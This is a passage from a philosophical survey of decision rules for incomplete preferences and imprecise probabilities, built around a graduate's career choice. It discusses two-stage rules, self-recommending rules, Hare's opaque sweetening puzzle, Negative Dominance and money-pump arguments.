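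Denœux regards a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. Under four axioms and some regularity assumptions, choice in complete ignorance can depend only on each option's worst and best outcomes. But the first axiom amounts to alpha and beta together, and beta was the condition that would make Conservatory impermissible because a better-paid legal job had appeared. Anyone who thinks that some options are incomparable has already rejected beta, and therefore the first axiom.

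### Rules in two stages

Since worst-case choice can permit beaten options, we could apply it only to the options that survive another rule. Levi applies it to the E-admissible options, and calls an option's worst case its security. For the graduate, the E-admissible options are Law and Conservatory, with lowest scores of 2 and 3, so she chooses Conservatory.

Without the law firm's offer, Conservatory and Teaching are each best under one function, and she chooses Teaching because its lowest score is higher. With the offer, Teaching is no longer best under either function, so it drops out at the first stage. She then chooses Conservatory because it has the higher lowest score of the two remaining options. The offer changes her choice from Teaching to Conservatory even though she turns it down.

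Bradley gives an example with payoffs in money, so the result can't be attributed to the choice of scale. One bet on a coin of unknown bias pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, and the rule picks the second because it is more secure. Suppose we add a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Whatever the bias, either this bet or the first is worth more than £4, so the sure £3 is no longer E-admissible. The rule then picks the first bet, because its worst case is nothing rather than a loss of £1. This violates Alpha, since the rule permits the first bet from the menu of three but not from the original pair.

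The reversal cannot happen if maximality is the first stage. Suppose the two-stage rule picks x from a large menu, and a smaller menu contains a maximal option y with a higher lowest score than x. Some option on the large menu must beat y, or the rule would have picked y over x. Then some maximal option beats y and scores at least as high as y under every function. Its lowest score is therefore higher than x's, so the rule would have picked it instead of x, which is a contradiction. This version recommends Teaching to the graduate whether or not Law is on the menu. As Bradley notes, it still fails independence, and it still needs a common scale.

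Bradley concludes that every proposed improvement on maximality has some flaw. Bradley later found that three newer rules, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, make it hard to make sense of an aversion to unknown chances when choices come one after another.

### Applying a rule to itself

Each of these objections relies on a condition that a rule's supporters may reject. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes a test that uses only the rule's own standards. In this test, your options are the decision rules themselves, and you do not know which decision you will face. A rule is self-recommending if it permits itself when applied to this menu. Pettigrew argues that a rule that excludes itself cannot be correct, because it can never be irrational to use a rule whose verdicts are all correct. Expected utility theory passes because it picks the option with the highest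 expected utility in every decision you might face, so by the same probabilities no other rule does better on average.

We can run the test on the graduate's beliefs about her exam. Her probability of passing runs from 0.5 to 0.8, and her utility is linear in small sums. A friend will offer her one ticket, which is equally likely to be one that pays £10 if she passes or one that pays £10 if she fails. The price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10. Here are three ways of deciding whether to buy:

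| Way of deciding | Buys the "pass" ticket | Buys the "fail" ticket | Expected gain if the chance of passing is 0.5 | Expected gain if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice | below £5 | below £2 | £1.03 | £1.48 |
| Maximality, with a coin toss when both buying and refusing are permitted | below £5, and half the time from £5 to £8 | below £2, and half the time from £2 to £5 | £1.03 | £1.48 |
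| Fixed cut-offs | below £6.50 | below £3.50 | £1.14 | £1.59 |

The cut-offs are those of someone whose probability of passing is exactly 0.65. Their expected gain is about 11p higher than that of worst-case choice at every probability in her range. If she used worst-case choice to pick between the two, she would therefore pick the cut-offs, because their lowest expected gain is £1.14 and that of worst-case choice is £1.03. Pettigrew finds the same result for random choices between two options, whenever the range of probabilities starts at 0, and for a range from 0.1 to 0.3.

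This is a serious problem for worst-case choice, because the rule settles what to do at nearly every price and she has no better way of following it. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) describes the resulting dilemma. If she uses worst-case choice to pick a strategy beforehand, she will plan to buy either ticket below £5, which has an expected gain of £1.25 whatever her chance of passing. But if the friend then offers the "fail" ticket at £4, the same rule requires her to refuse, because the ticket might be worth only £2.

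Pettigrew's 2023 draft counts maximality among the rules that fail. It assumes that when a rule permits both options, a tie-breaker unrelated to the decision picks one, like the coin in the second row. Tossing the coin does badly because she buys as often as she does with the cut-offs, but at higher prices. Yet the cut-offs follow maximality too. With them, she never buys a "pass" ticket above £8 or refuses one below £5, and she never buys a "fail" ticket above £5 or refuses one below £2. The coin's poor result therefore doesn't show that every way of following maximality does badly.

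If you take any one probability function in the set and always choose what is best according to it, no other strategy has a higher expected utility under that function, so no other strategy beats yours. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) therefore conclude that the popular rules for sets of probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require strategies that match expected utility theory and often forbid picking at random.

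The conclusion is still uncomfortable for anyone who likes maximality because it allows more freedom of choice. If the graduate expects many such offers, she should buy at £6.49 and refuse at £6.51, as if she had a definite probability. But the argument does not determine which probability she should use. Cut-offs based on 0.6 or 0.7 are equally unbeaten, so she can choose any of them as long as she sticks to it. The argument also requires her to know roughly which decisions are coming, and it has little force for a choice of career that she makes once.

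Passing the test proves little, as Pettigrew concedes, because a rule that permits everything also permits itself. The test can also lead to a regress, since applying a rule to a menu of rules is another decision, which needs a rule of its own. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people in daily life eventually stop asking how to decide, and asks what makes stopping rational.

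### Picking from what is left

The graduate may stop at maximality and take any one of the three jobs. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) lists picking instead of choosing as one way people reduce the burden of a decision. If two options were equally good, she would lose nothing by picking. But Law and Conservatory differ by 7 points under each function, so she can't say that it makes no difference which she takes, only that her values don't settle which to take.

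She could flip a coin to choose. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends this, arguing that a random device has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. But Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, shows that even when two options are equally good, some risk-averse people should prefer taking one outright to flipping a coin, if at least one of the options is a gamble.

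When options are incomparable, maximality can permit an agent to choose either of two options but forbid her to toss a coin between them, and this difficulty does not depend on aversion to risk. Bradley describes bets worth (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (1, 1) in two states. If the agent knows nothing about which state holds, all three are maximal, yet a fair toss between the first two is worth nothing in either state, so the third beats it. The graduate would be in the same position if the school improved its offer to (7, 7). She could still take Law, Conservatory or Teaching, but a toss between Law and Conservatory would have expected utilities of 6.5 and 5.5, so Teaching would beat it.

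This objection does not apply to acting on impulse if she cannot say how likely she is to take either job. She might, for all she knows, be certain to take Law, which is better than Teaching under u₁, so Teaching does not beat acting on impulse. But it would be strange if not knowing her own impulses made following them more reasonable than tossing a coin. She does better to choose some weighting of music and income, even an arbitrary one, and take the job it ranks first. With Teaching at (7, 7), equal weights rank Teaching first, and no lottery over the three jobs beats it.

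## Lotteries over options that cannot be compared

With Teaching improved to (7, 7), tossing a coin between Law and Conservatory was a mistake, although the graduate could have taken either job outright. Conversely, a lottery can score higher than an alternative under both functions even though she prefers none of its prizes to that alternative. The maximality rule then requires her to choose the lottery over the alternative, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Much of the debate starts from a puzzle about two opaque boxes in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010).

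### Two boxes and a bonus

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of the graduate's sight. If it lands heads, he puts the Law contract in box one and the Conservatory contract in box two. If it lands tails, he swaps them. He then puts a bonus in box one while she watches. The bonus adds 0.5 to the value of either job under both utility functions. She must choose one box and take what is inside.

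| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box one | Law with bonus (10.5, 2.5) | Conservatory with bonus (3.5, 9.5) | (7, 6) |
| Box two | Conservatory (3, 9) | Law (10, 2) | (6.5, 5.5) |

Box one scores higher under both functions, so the maximality rule requires her to take it. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between Law with the bonus and plain Conservatory, and if it landed tails, between Conservatory with the bonus and plain Law. She prefers neither option in either case, so she knows in advance that box one does not hold a job she prefers to the one in box two.

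### The case for taking the bonus

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, set out two arguments that Hare gives for taking box one. Applied to the graduate, one of them runs:

1. If she has a reason to take box one rather than box two, and no reason to take box two rather than box one, she must take box one.
2. The bonus is a reason to take box one.
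3. Each box is equally likely to hold either job, so she has no reason to take box two.

Bales and colleagues accept the first premise but deny the second, because she only gets the bonus together with a job, and she doesn't prefer either job with the bonus to the other job without it. They support this with a case in which counting reasons separately goes wrong. A charity will give you a voucher for a suit shop or one for a casual clothes shop, and a coin decides which voucher goes in which of two boxes. The right-hand box also gets a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and both boxes get a suit as well. You should take the left-hand box, because only that box can give you casual clothes together with a suit, which would be far better for you than any other combination. Counting reasons separately would favor the right-hand box, because both boxes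 have the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar.

The case shows that the value of an extra can depend on what comes with it. But the graduate's bonus adds 0.5 to either job under both functions, and nothing else in the boxes changes its value.

In his other argument, Hare compares her choice with a simpler one. Suppose a single box holds Law or Conservatory, depending on the coin, and she can take it with or without the bonus. She should take the bonus, because she prefers either job with it. The two-box choice offers the same chances of the same outcomes, so if only those chances matter, she should take the bonus there too.

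Bales and colleagues deny that only the chances matter. They point out that the comparison breaks down when the odds are uneven. Suppose a die puts Law in box one on a six and in box two otherwise. With a single box, the bonus would be worth taking whatever the odds, but now box one scores about (4.7, 8.3) and box two about (8.8, 3.2), so the maximality rule permits both. They find this mismatch surprising, but it makes sense because box one is now mostly a chance of Conservatory and box two mostly a chance of Law, and she cannot rank those jobs. The rule requires taking the bonus only if the chance of Law in box one is between about 0.46 and 0.54, where the two boxes are nearly the same lottery.

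A more general argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer one lottery to another if it gives you the same chances of better outcomes. Box one does this by replacing a half chance of Law with a half chance of Law plus a bonus, and likewise for Conservatory. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that the principle holds even when some outcomes are incomparable.

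We can reach the same verdict by imagining a third box that holds Conservatory with the bonus on heads and Law with the bonus on tails. The third box is better than box two however the coin lands. It differs from box one only in which side of a fair coin brings which job, so the graduate should be indifferent between boxes one and three. She should therefore prefer box one to box two. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why it matters which job goes with heads.

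### The case for being free to refuse

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness: an option is permissible if, however the world turns out, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Box two passes this test. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reconstruct what they consider the best argument for such principles, which for the graduate would be:

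1. She can be certain that if she looked inside the boxes, she would not prefer box one.
2. If she can be certain that she would not prefer box one with full information, she is permitted not to prefer it now.
3. So she is permitted not to prefer box one now.

They reject the second step, because we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose both boxes hold Law and a hidden coin toss decides which one gets the bonus. The graduate is certain that she would prefer one of the boxes if she looked, but she should be indifferent now. Or suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She is certain that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if she stands to lose more than she could win, she may still be required not to bet. So anyone who defends the second step has to explain why we should adopt the lack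 of preference we would have with full information, when we should not adopt these other attitudes.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, appeals instead to the purpose of choosing well, which is to achieve something of value. Taking box one is certain not to give the graduate a job she prefers to the one she would otherwise get, and Schoenfield accuses those who still require it of an "expected-value fetish". The accusation does not apply here, because stochastic dominance is enough to require box one and does not involve expected value.

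Francis and Gustafsson press a further problem. If a lack of preference between two outcomes counts for nothing either way, then one lottery should be better than another whenever its outcome is preferred in some state and the agent has no preference in the rest. Consider three equally likely states, with Law+ as the better-paid legal post:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Law+ | Conservatory | Law |
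| Lottery B | Law | Law+ | Conservatory |
| Lottery C | Conservatory | Law | Law+ |

By that reasoning, A is better than B because of state 1, B is better than C because of state 2, and C is better than A because of state 3, so her preferences form a cycle. Bales and colleagues endorse a stronger version of their principle that leads to such cycles in choices between pairs, but their case against Hare needs only the weaker version, which does not.

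The mistake in this reasoning is to treat "no preference" as a difference of zero. On heads, the graduate's box one is 7.5 ahead under u₁ and 6.5 behind under u₂. On tails, it is 6.5 behind under u₁ and 7.5 ahead under u₂. Under each function, these large differences have opposite signs, so they cancel out over the two sides of the coin except for the bonus.

Lederman's objection in *Of marbles and matchsticks* also counts against the weaker principle. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She has no preference for or against giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she isn't indifferent to these trades either. She values a gamble involving only one of the two goods at the average number she would win. In one game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so it is worth nothing to her. In another, she loses two marbles on heads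 and wins four on tails, so it is worth one marble, and she should prefer it to the first.

Yet on heads, choosing the marble game instead of the matchstick game means trading two marbles for four matchsticks, which she does not prefer. On tails, it means trading four matchsticks for four marbles, which is worse than another trade she does not prefer. So Competitiveness permits the matchstick game. This is a serious drawback of Competitiveness, because the case for the marble game depends only on how she values each good by itself.

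Hare's own theory on this side, deferentialism, has an even more serious drawback. It permits box two because the graduate may score heads by u₂, which favours Conservatory, and tails by u₁, which favours Law. Lederman shows that the same freedom would permit Mira to turn down a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one, because she could give matchsticks almost no weight if she wins and almost all the weight if she loses.

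### Negative dominance

Someone who takes the bonus may still object to a different verdict. Suppose the graduate can have either Teaching or a lottery with an even chance of Law and Conservatory. As we saw, the lottery beats Teaching under both functions, so the maximality rule requires it, although she prefers neither job to Teaching. This verdict violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance. It holds that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

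Negative Dominance allows the graduate to take the bonus in Hare's puzzle, because Law with the bonus, which might be in box one, is better than plain Law, which might be in box two. The principle does not depend on which outcomes occur in the same state, so it is weaker than Competitiveness and consistent with stochastic dominance. The third-box argument also does not affect its implication about Teaching, because swapping the sides of the coin leaves a lottery over the same two jobs.

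Nobody disputes Negative Dominance for an agent with complete preferences. It then requires only that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second. Lederman argues that the principle is just as plausible without completeness. The graduate will end up with one of the jobs, not a lottery. Unless she enjoys tossing coins or wants to avoid deciding, it is hard to see what could explain a preference for the lottery other than a preference for one of the jobs.

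Lederman adds that it would be bizarre to let someone choose any of three options but forbid one of them when the other two are replaced by a coin toss between them. Yet the maximality rule permits Teaching when Law and Conservatory are also available, and forbids it when the only alternative is a coin toss between those two. This is less of a problem for E-admissibility, which already forbids Teaching when all three options are available, but Lederman shares Seamus Bradley's objection to that restriction.

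The lottery can also be very likely to disappoint. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) argues that Hare's preferred theory, prospectism, has a worse problem than the charge that it violates a dominance principle. Prospectism amounts to E-admissibility with a representor that contains every utility function consistent with the agent's preferences. Lederman describes a kind of gamble that such theories require even though it is never better than the alternative and is probably worse.

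For the graduate, such a lottery could give an 80 percent chance of the teaching job at slightly lower pay, scored (4.9, 4.9), and a 10 percent chance each of Law and Conservatory. The lottery scores (5.22, 5.02), so the maximality rule requires her to take it instead of Teaching. Yet she would most likely get a slightly worse version of Teaching, and otherwise a job she doesn't prefer to Teaching.

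### How independence creates the conflict

One could suspect that the trouble comes from averaging scores. Lederman shows that it follows from independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions leaves their ranking unchanged, together with Mira's attitude to gambles over a single good. The proof uses a four-sided die:

| Roll | Original die | Improved die |
|---|---|---|
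| 1 | win 4 matchsticks | win 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | lose 4 matchsticks | lose 4 matchsticks, win 4 marbles |
| 3 | win 4 marbles | win 4 marbles |
| 4 | lose 4 marbles | lose 4 marbles, win 4 matchsticks |

Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. Rolling the original die gives her each of these gambles half the time, so by independence she is indifferent between rolling it and keeping what she has. The improved die adds four marbles to one of the losses and four matchsticks to the other, so she prefers rolling it to keeping what she has.

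On the improved die, rolls 2 and 3 each give her four marbles, but one of them also takes four matchsticks. She values an even chance of these two rolls the same as trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She values an even chance of rolls 1 and 4 the same as trading two marbles for four matchsticks. By independence, she can replace each pair of rolls with the matching trade, which turns the die into a coin toss between the two trades. She must therefore prefer this toss to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither trade on its own.

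The graduate's lottery has the same structure, with Teaching in place of what Mira already has. The theorem that represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions assumes the independence axiom, so anyone who uses expected utilities across such a set accepts it. The conflict then arises whenever a mixture beats an option that none of its components beats.

### Giving up independence

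Lederman proves that Mira can keep Negative Dominance if she gives up independence. She then still obeys stochastic dominance, and she values a gamble at the average value of its prizes whenever she can rank them all against one another. She would take a coin toss between winning four of each good and losing two of each, because she can rank those prizes. She need not take the toss between the two hard trades.

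It is hard to explain why independence should fail here. Some philosophers and economists reject the axiom because they think people may reasonably be averse to risk, but they usually treat this aversion as optional. Lederman's theory would require even people who are neutral about risk to violate independence. On this theory, the step most likely to fail is the last one in the proof, where Mira replaces each pair of rolls with a trade she values equally, but Lederman does not find rejecting that step appealing. Rejecting independence would also mean giving up the maximality rule as applied to expected utilities.

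### Giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson argue that Negative Dominance rests on a mistaken view of the point of choosing. Suppose an employer offers you either $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and vacation linearly, the sure package is better on average in both respects, and you could reasonably prefer it to the toss even if you can't rank it against either of the toss's possible outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson think that forbidding this preference, as Negative Dominance does, gives too much importance to overall rankings and too little to the pay and vacation on which the rankings depend.

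The same reasoning explains the graduate's preference for the lottery. Compared with Teaching, Law is 5 points better under u₁ and 3 worse under u₂, while Conservatory is 2 worse under u₁ and 4 better under u₂. An even chance of each is better than Teaching by an average of 1.5 points under u₁ and 0.5 under u₂. She can therefore prefer the lottery to Teaching because of what the jobs offer, even though she prefers neither job to Teaching.

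In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suggest a weaker principle that keeps much of the appeal of Negative Dominance. One lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion of the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The better outcome may differ between completions. For example, Law is better than Teaching under u₁, and Conservatory is better than Teaching under u₂.

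Unanimous preference always satisfies this condition when the completions are the functions in the representor. If one lottery has a higher expected utility than another under some function, at least one of its outcomes must have a higher utility under that function than at least one of the other's outcomes. Otherwise, its average utility could not be higher.

The weaker principle fits best with the view that one of the two jobs is better than Teaching, though it is indeterminate which. Lederman notes that people who deny that there is a complete ranking can't explain the preference this way. They can still rely on the average gains, but then they must accept that a lottery can be better without any prospect of a better outcome.

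### Two sisters

Tarsney and colleagues also show that giving up independence may not be enough to keep Negative Dominance. Suppose the graduate has a sister with the same two utility functions, and a coin flip decides both their careers. We measure how good an outcome is overall by adding the sisters' scores under each function. Law+ again scores (10.5, 2.5).

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan one | graduate Law, sister Conservatory: (13, 11) | graduate Conservatory, sister Law: (13, 11) |
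| Plan two | graduate Law+, sister Law: (20.5, 4.5) | both Conservatory: (6, 18) |

Each sister has an even chance of a legal or a musical career under both plans. Plan two gives the graduate the better legal post and leaves her sister's chances unchanged, so it seems better overall. But neither outcome of plan two is better than either outcome of plan one, so Negative Dominance implies that plan two is not better.

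This argument does not use independence. It needs only the principle, which Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, that a plan is better overall if it gives some people the same chances of better lives and everyone else equally good chances. They present the clash as evidence against incomparability, and the revised version of the paper is titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. But they think that someone committed to incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. Their argument also applies to views on which adding a person with a certain kind of life to the world is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

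One could instead reject Personal Good because it is based only on each person's chances and leaves out how equal the sisters' lives turn out. But this egalitarian objection would have little to do with incomparability, and it would support plan two here, since both sisters get similar jobs whichever way the coin lands.

The clash is also weaker evidence against incomparability than it first appears, because Tarsney and colleagues show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance, if unrestricted, conflict even for someone with a single utility function that ranks every outcome. Their example has infinitely many possible outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. In the first outcome, one person has a life worth −1. In the second, that person's life is worth +1, but two others exist with lives worth −1. In the third, these three people have lives worth +1 and four more have lives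 worth −1, and the pattern continues. Each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, yet the total is −1 in every outcome. Reversing all the signs gives each person only a one-third chance of a good life but guarantees a total of +1. Personal Good favours the original lottery, but anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare would violate Negative Dominance by preferring it.

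## Sequences of choices that leave the agent worse off

When the graduate makes several decisions in a row, the maximality rule can permit each of her choices even though together they leave her worse off, according to both of her utility functions, than she could have been. Several philosophers and economists argue from such cases that a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

### Two swaps and a lower salary

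Suppose the graduate has accepted Law+, the better-paid legal post, which scores (10.5, 2.5). On Monday the conservatory offers her a job, which scores (3, 9). Neither job beats the other, so she may switch. On Tuesday the law firm tells her that Law+ is no longer available but the ordinary post, Law, which scores (10, 2), is still open. Neither Law nor Conservatory beats the other, so she may switch again. She then holds a job that is half a point worse under both functions than the one she started with.

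Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because whoever arranges the swaps can keep the difference. If the firm's post got a little worse on each round, after fourteen rounds she would hold a legal job at (3.5, −4.5), seven points below Law+ under each function. The swaps stop soon afterwards, because Conservatory beats any legal job that scores below 3 under u₁.

A series of permitted swaps never leaves an agent with one utility function worse off, because none of the swaps lowers her utility.

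However, nothing compels the graduate to make these swaps. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require every step, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit it. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x is open to a forcing pump. The graduate is not open to one, because any swap she is required to make raises her score under both functions. Petersen proves that when all outcomes are certain, even an agent who never looks ahead is safe from forcing pumps if her preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition, which excludes cycles containing a strict preference. Her preferences need not be transitive.

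The danger therefore comes from carelessness. If the graduate tossed a coin at each choice, she would have a 1/4 chance of ending up in the ordinary legal post.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known case concerns beliefs and comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Someone tells you that they will offer you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, first bet A and then, as soon as you have decided, bet B. You care only about money and value it in proportion to the amount, and you know that your opinion about the rain will not change between the offers. Your probability for rain is the range from 0.1 to 0.8.

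| What you accept | Rain | No rain | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Only B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet on its own is better than nothing under some of your probabilities and worse under others, so the maximality rule permits you to refuse it. If you refuse each in turn, you get nothing, although accepting both would have earned you $5 whatever the weather.

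A person with a single probability for rain cannot reject both bets. She accepts A if her probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Someone nearly certain of rain does better with B alone, so not everyone should take both.

Bet B amounts to buying, for $10, a ticket that pays $25 if it rains. Bet A amounts to selling the same ticket for $15. Both prices fall inside Bewley's gap between buying and selling prices, here $2.50 to $20. We can build a pair of bets like Elga's from two different prices inside any such gap, so the difficulty arises however narrow the gap is.

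### From bad sequences to a complete ranking

The argument from these cases has four premises:

1. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, there are sequences of decisions in which she may make each of several choices, considered by itself, and end up with something worse than she could have had.
2. What she may choose at any point depends only on what she can still bring about, and not on what she has already turned down.
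3. If she may make each choice in a sequence, she may make all of them.
4. A rational agent may not knowingly end up with one thing when she could have had another that she prefers.

The first three premises imply that the graduate may go from Law+ to Law, and the fourth implies that she may not. Supporters of the argument conclude that rational preferences are complete and, in Elga's case, that rational probabilities are exact. The argument depends most on the second premise, and most replies deny it. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the axioms of expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), calls this premise decision-tree separability.

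Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988. He assumes that the outcomes a rational agent may end up with depend only on which outcomes are available, not on how the choices are arranged in time, and that she treats the rest of any sequence as a decision in its own right. From a menu of Law+, Law and Conservatory, the maximality rule permits Law+ and Conservatory. The graduate could instead face the same three jobs in two steps, first deciding whether to keep Law+ and, if she gives it up, choosing between the other two. She may give it up, because she is permitted to end with Conservatory. She may then take either Law or Conservatory, so she may end with Law, which the rule does not permit when she chooses from all three at once.

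To avoid the contradiction, whenever a smaller menu contains some of the options permitted from a larger one, exactly those options must be permitted from the smaller one. This condition amounts to alpha and beta together, and so to a complete ranking. The graduate's two swaps are therefore the same violation of beta described earlier, but over two days. Anyone who rejects beta for a single menu has some reason to doubt Hammond's assumptions, which require it for every menu.

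Elga relies on one case instead of a general principle. The main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in the situation described will accept at least one bet. Elga admits having no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine vividly someone who cares only about money, knows everything about the arrangement and still refuses both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the premise does not follow from the familiar principle against choosing dominated options. The agent decides about bet A and later about bet B, so she never chooses between taking both and taking neither.

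### Choosing a whole plan

The graduate could, however, compare the possible sequences before she starts. On Monday she has three plans, which end in Law+, Conservatory and Law. If she applies the maximality rule to these plans, it excludes the one that ends in Law. In Elga's case, the rule excludes refusing both bets, because accepting both pays $5 more, and permits the other three plans.

A plan helps only if she keeps to it. Once she has given up Law+, or refused bet A, the plan that the rule excluded is one of two that no remaining option beats, so the rule now permits it. Elga discusses several ways of making the later choice consistent with the earlier one and rejects them all.

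One way to avoid such losses is to impose a rule that always gives definite verdicts. Under the midpoint rule, an agent evaluates bets by the middle of her range, so someone whose range is 0.1 to 0.8 pays at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too thin to support a price of exactly $45. Sarah Moss noticed that people who follow the rule also do not always bet like someone with exact probabilities, as Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose three states, exactly one of which will occur, have probabilities that range from 0.1 to 0.35, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.35 to 0.65. The midpoints are 0.225, 0.3 and 0.5, so someone who priced a $100 ticket on each state separately would value the three tickets at $102.50 in total, although together they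 pay exactly $100.

A second way is to let the agent's set shrink when she acts. When she refuses bet A, she discards every probability under which refusing was a mistake. Her range narrows from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, so she accepts B. Elga replies that this makes her change her mind about the weather without evidence. If her range were wide enough to permit either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain.

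That is a good objection for beliefs but a weaker one for values. A graduate who gives up a well-paid legal post to play the piano may settle how much music matters to her by making that choice, without discovering any new fact. But the story also allows her values to remain as unsettled as they were on Sunday.

A third approach restricts her conduct and leaves her opinions alone. She might have to form a plan when she refuses A, and carry it out by accepting B. Or it might be irrational to complete the sequence "refuse A, refuse B", even though each refusal is acceptable by itself. Elga makes the same objection to both proposals. Suppose Sally cares only about money. In one situation she refuses A and is then offered B, and in the other she is offered only B. Each choice about B would affect her wealth in the same way in both situations, so they are alike in every respect she cares about.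 Yet under both proposals she may refuse B in the second situation but not in the first. If she disliked breaking plans, she could take that into account, but by assumption she cares only about money. Elga compares a bare requirement not to break plans with a bare requirement not to break mirrors.

This is the strongest argument for the second premise, but it assumes that what Sally cares about settles what she should do. With incomplete preferences, it doesn't. She has to accept or refuse B on some other basis, such as a coin flip or her mood, and these don't matter to her either. Her memory of having refused A is no worse a basis, and if she always uses it, she never forgoes a sure $5. Using it never requires her to choose something she disprefers. Elga can still say that she would be unwise to ignore it, but not that she would be irrational, and this is a much weaker conclusion than that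 her probabilities must be exact.

### Foreseeing one's own choices

Some rules for imprecise probabilities avoid the trap without any appeal to the past. Chandler shows this for worst-case choice, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich reached the same conclusion in 2012. An agent who knows that she will still follow the rule when B arrives can work out in advance what she will do:

| After | Lowest expected gain if she accepts B | Lowest expected gain if she refuses B | So she |
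|---|---|---|---|
| accepting A | $5 | −$5 | accepts B |
| refusing A | −$7.50 | 0 | refuses B |

Her first decision is therefore between ending with both bets and ending with neither, and under worst-case choice she accepts A. She treats B differently depending on whether she already holds A, but Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why Sally's case does not count against this. The agent here cares about the lowest expected gain, which really does differ, because B is risky by itself and safe once she holds A.

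Chandler proves that this works for any range. Let a be the lowest probability of rain. If a is above 0.4, B has a positive expected gain under every probability in the range, so she will accept B if she has refused A. If a is 0.4 or less, refusing A is worth at most $0 in the worst case. Accepting A is worth at least $5 in the worst case, because she can then accept B too, and will refuse it only if her worst case with A alone is better than $5. So she accepts A.

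The proof assumes that she is certain she will choose rationally later, knows her own beliefs, is sure that they won't change, and will remember what she did. Chandler adds these conditions to Elga's principle to obtain a weaker one, and finds that maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance violate even that. Suppose a person's set contains only two functions, one certain of rain and the other certain that it will stay dry. Whatever she does about A, both accepting and refusing B will be permitted, so her theory doesn't tell her what she will do. Let her give each an even chance. According to the function that is certain of rain, accepting A then has an expected gain of −$2.50 and refusing it has one of $7.50. She may therefore refuse A, and afterwards she may refuse B. (Chandler's own sums use the function that is certain of dry weather, under which accepting A is better, but the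 other function gives the result.)

Elga concedes that worst-case choice escapes the argument, but notes that the rule violates classical axioms and can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. These problems are in addition to the faults described earlier.

Mahtani objects more generally to any reply that relies on foresight. People seem to have imprecise probabilities exactly when they waver. Suppose your probability for rain in London on some distant New Year's Day runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and a bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if it rains. You would buy one for five cents and refuse to pay ninety, but at around fifty you would decide on a whim. The bookmaker offers you bets at 50 and 51 cents, loses the slips, and comes back five minutes later with the same offers. You might accept both bets the first time and refuse both the second. Someone who wavers like this can't predict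 whether she will accept B, so she can't reason backwards from that choice.

A supporter of worst-case choice could answer that the rule is about how people should choose, not how they do. Mahtani replies that this defence requires the agent to follow the rule literally and reliably, which removes the wavering that made imprecise probabilities attractive. Wavering is also a problem for Elga. If only exact probabilities are rational, and exact probabilities bring stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational nearly all the time, in the ordinary sense in which refusing both bets is stupid. Mahtani therefore thinks that planning and restrictions on sequences remain serious contenders. Both can explain why people who waver over single bets avoid refusing both when they see both coming, although Elga's objection remains unanswered.

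### Is a permitted mistake a problem?

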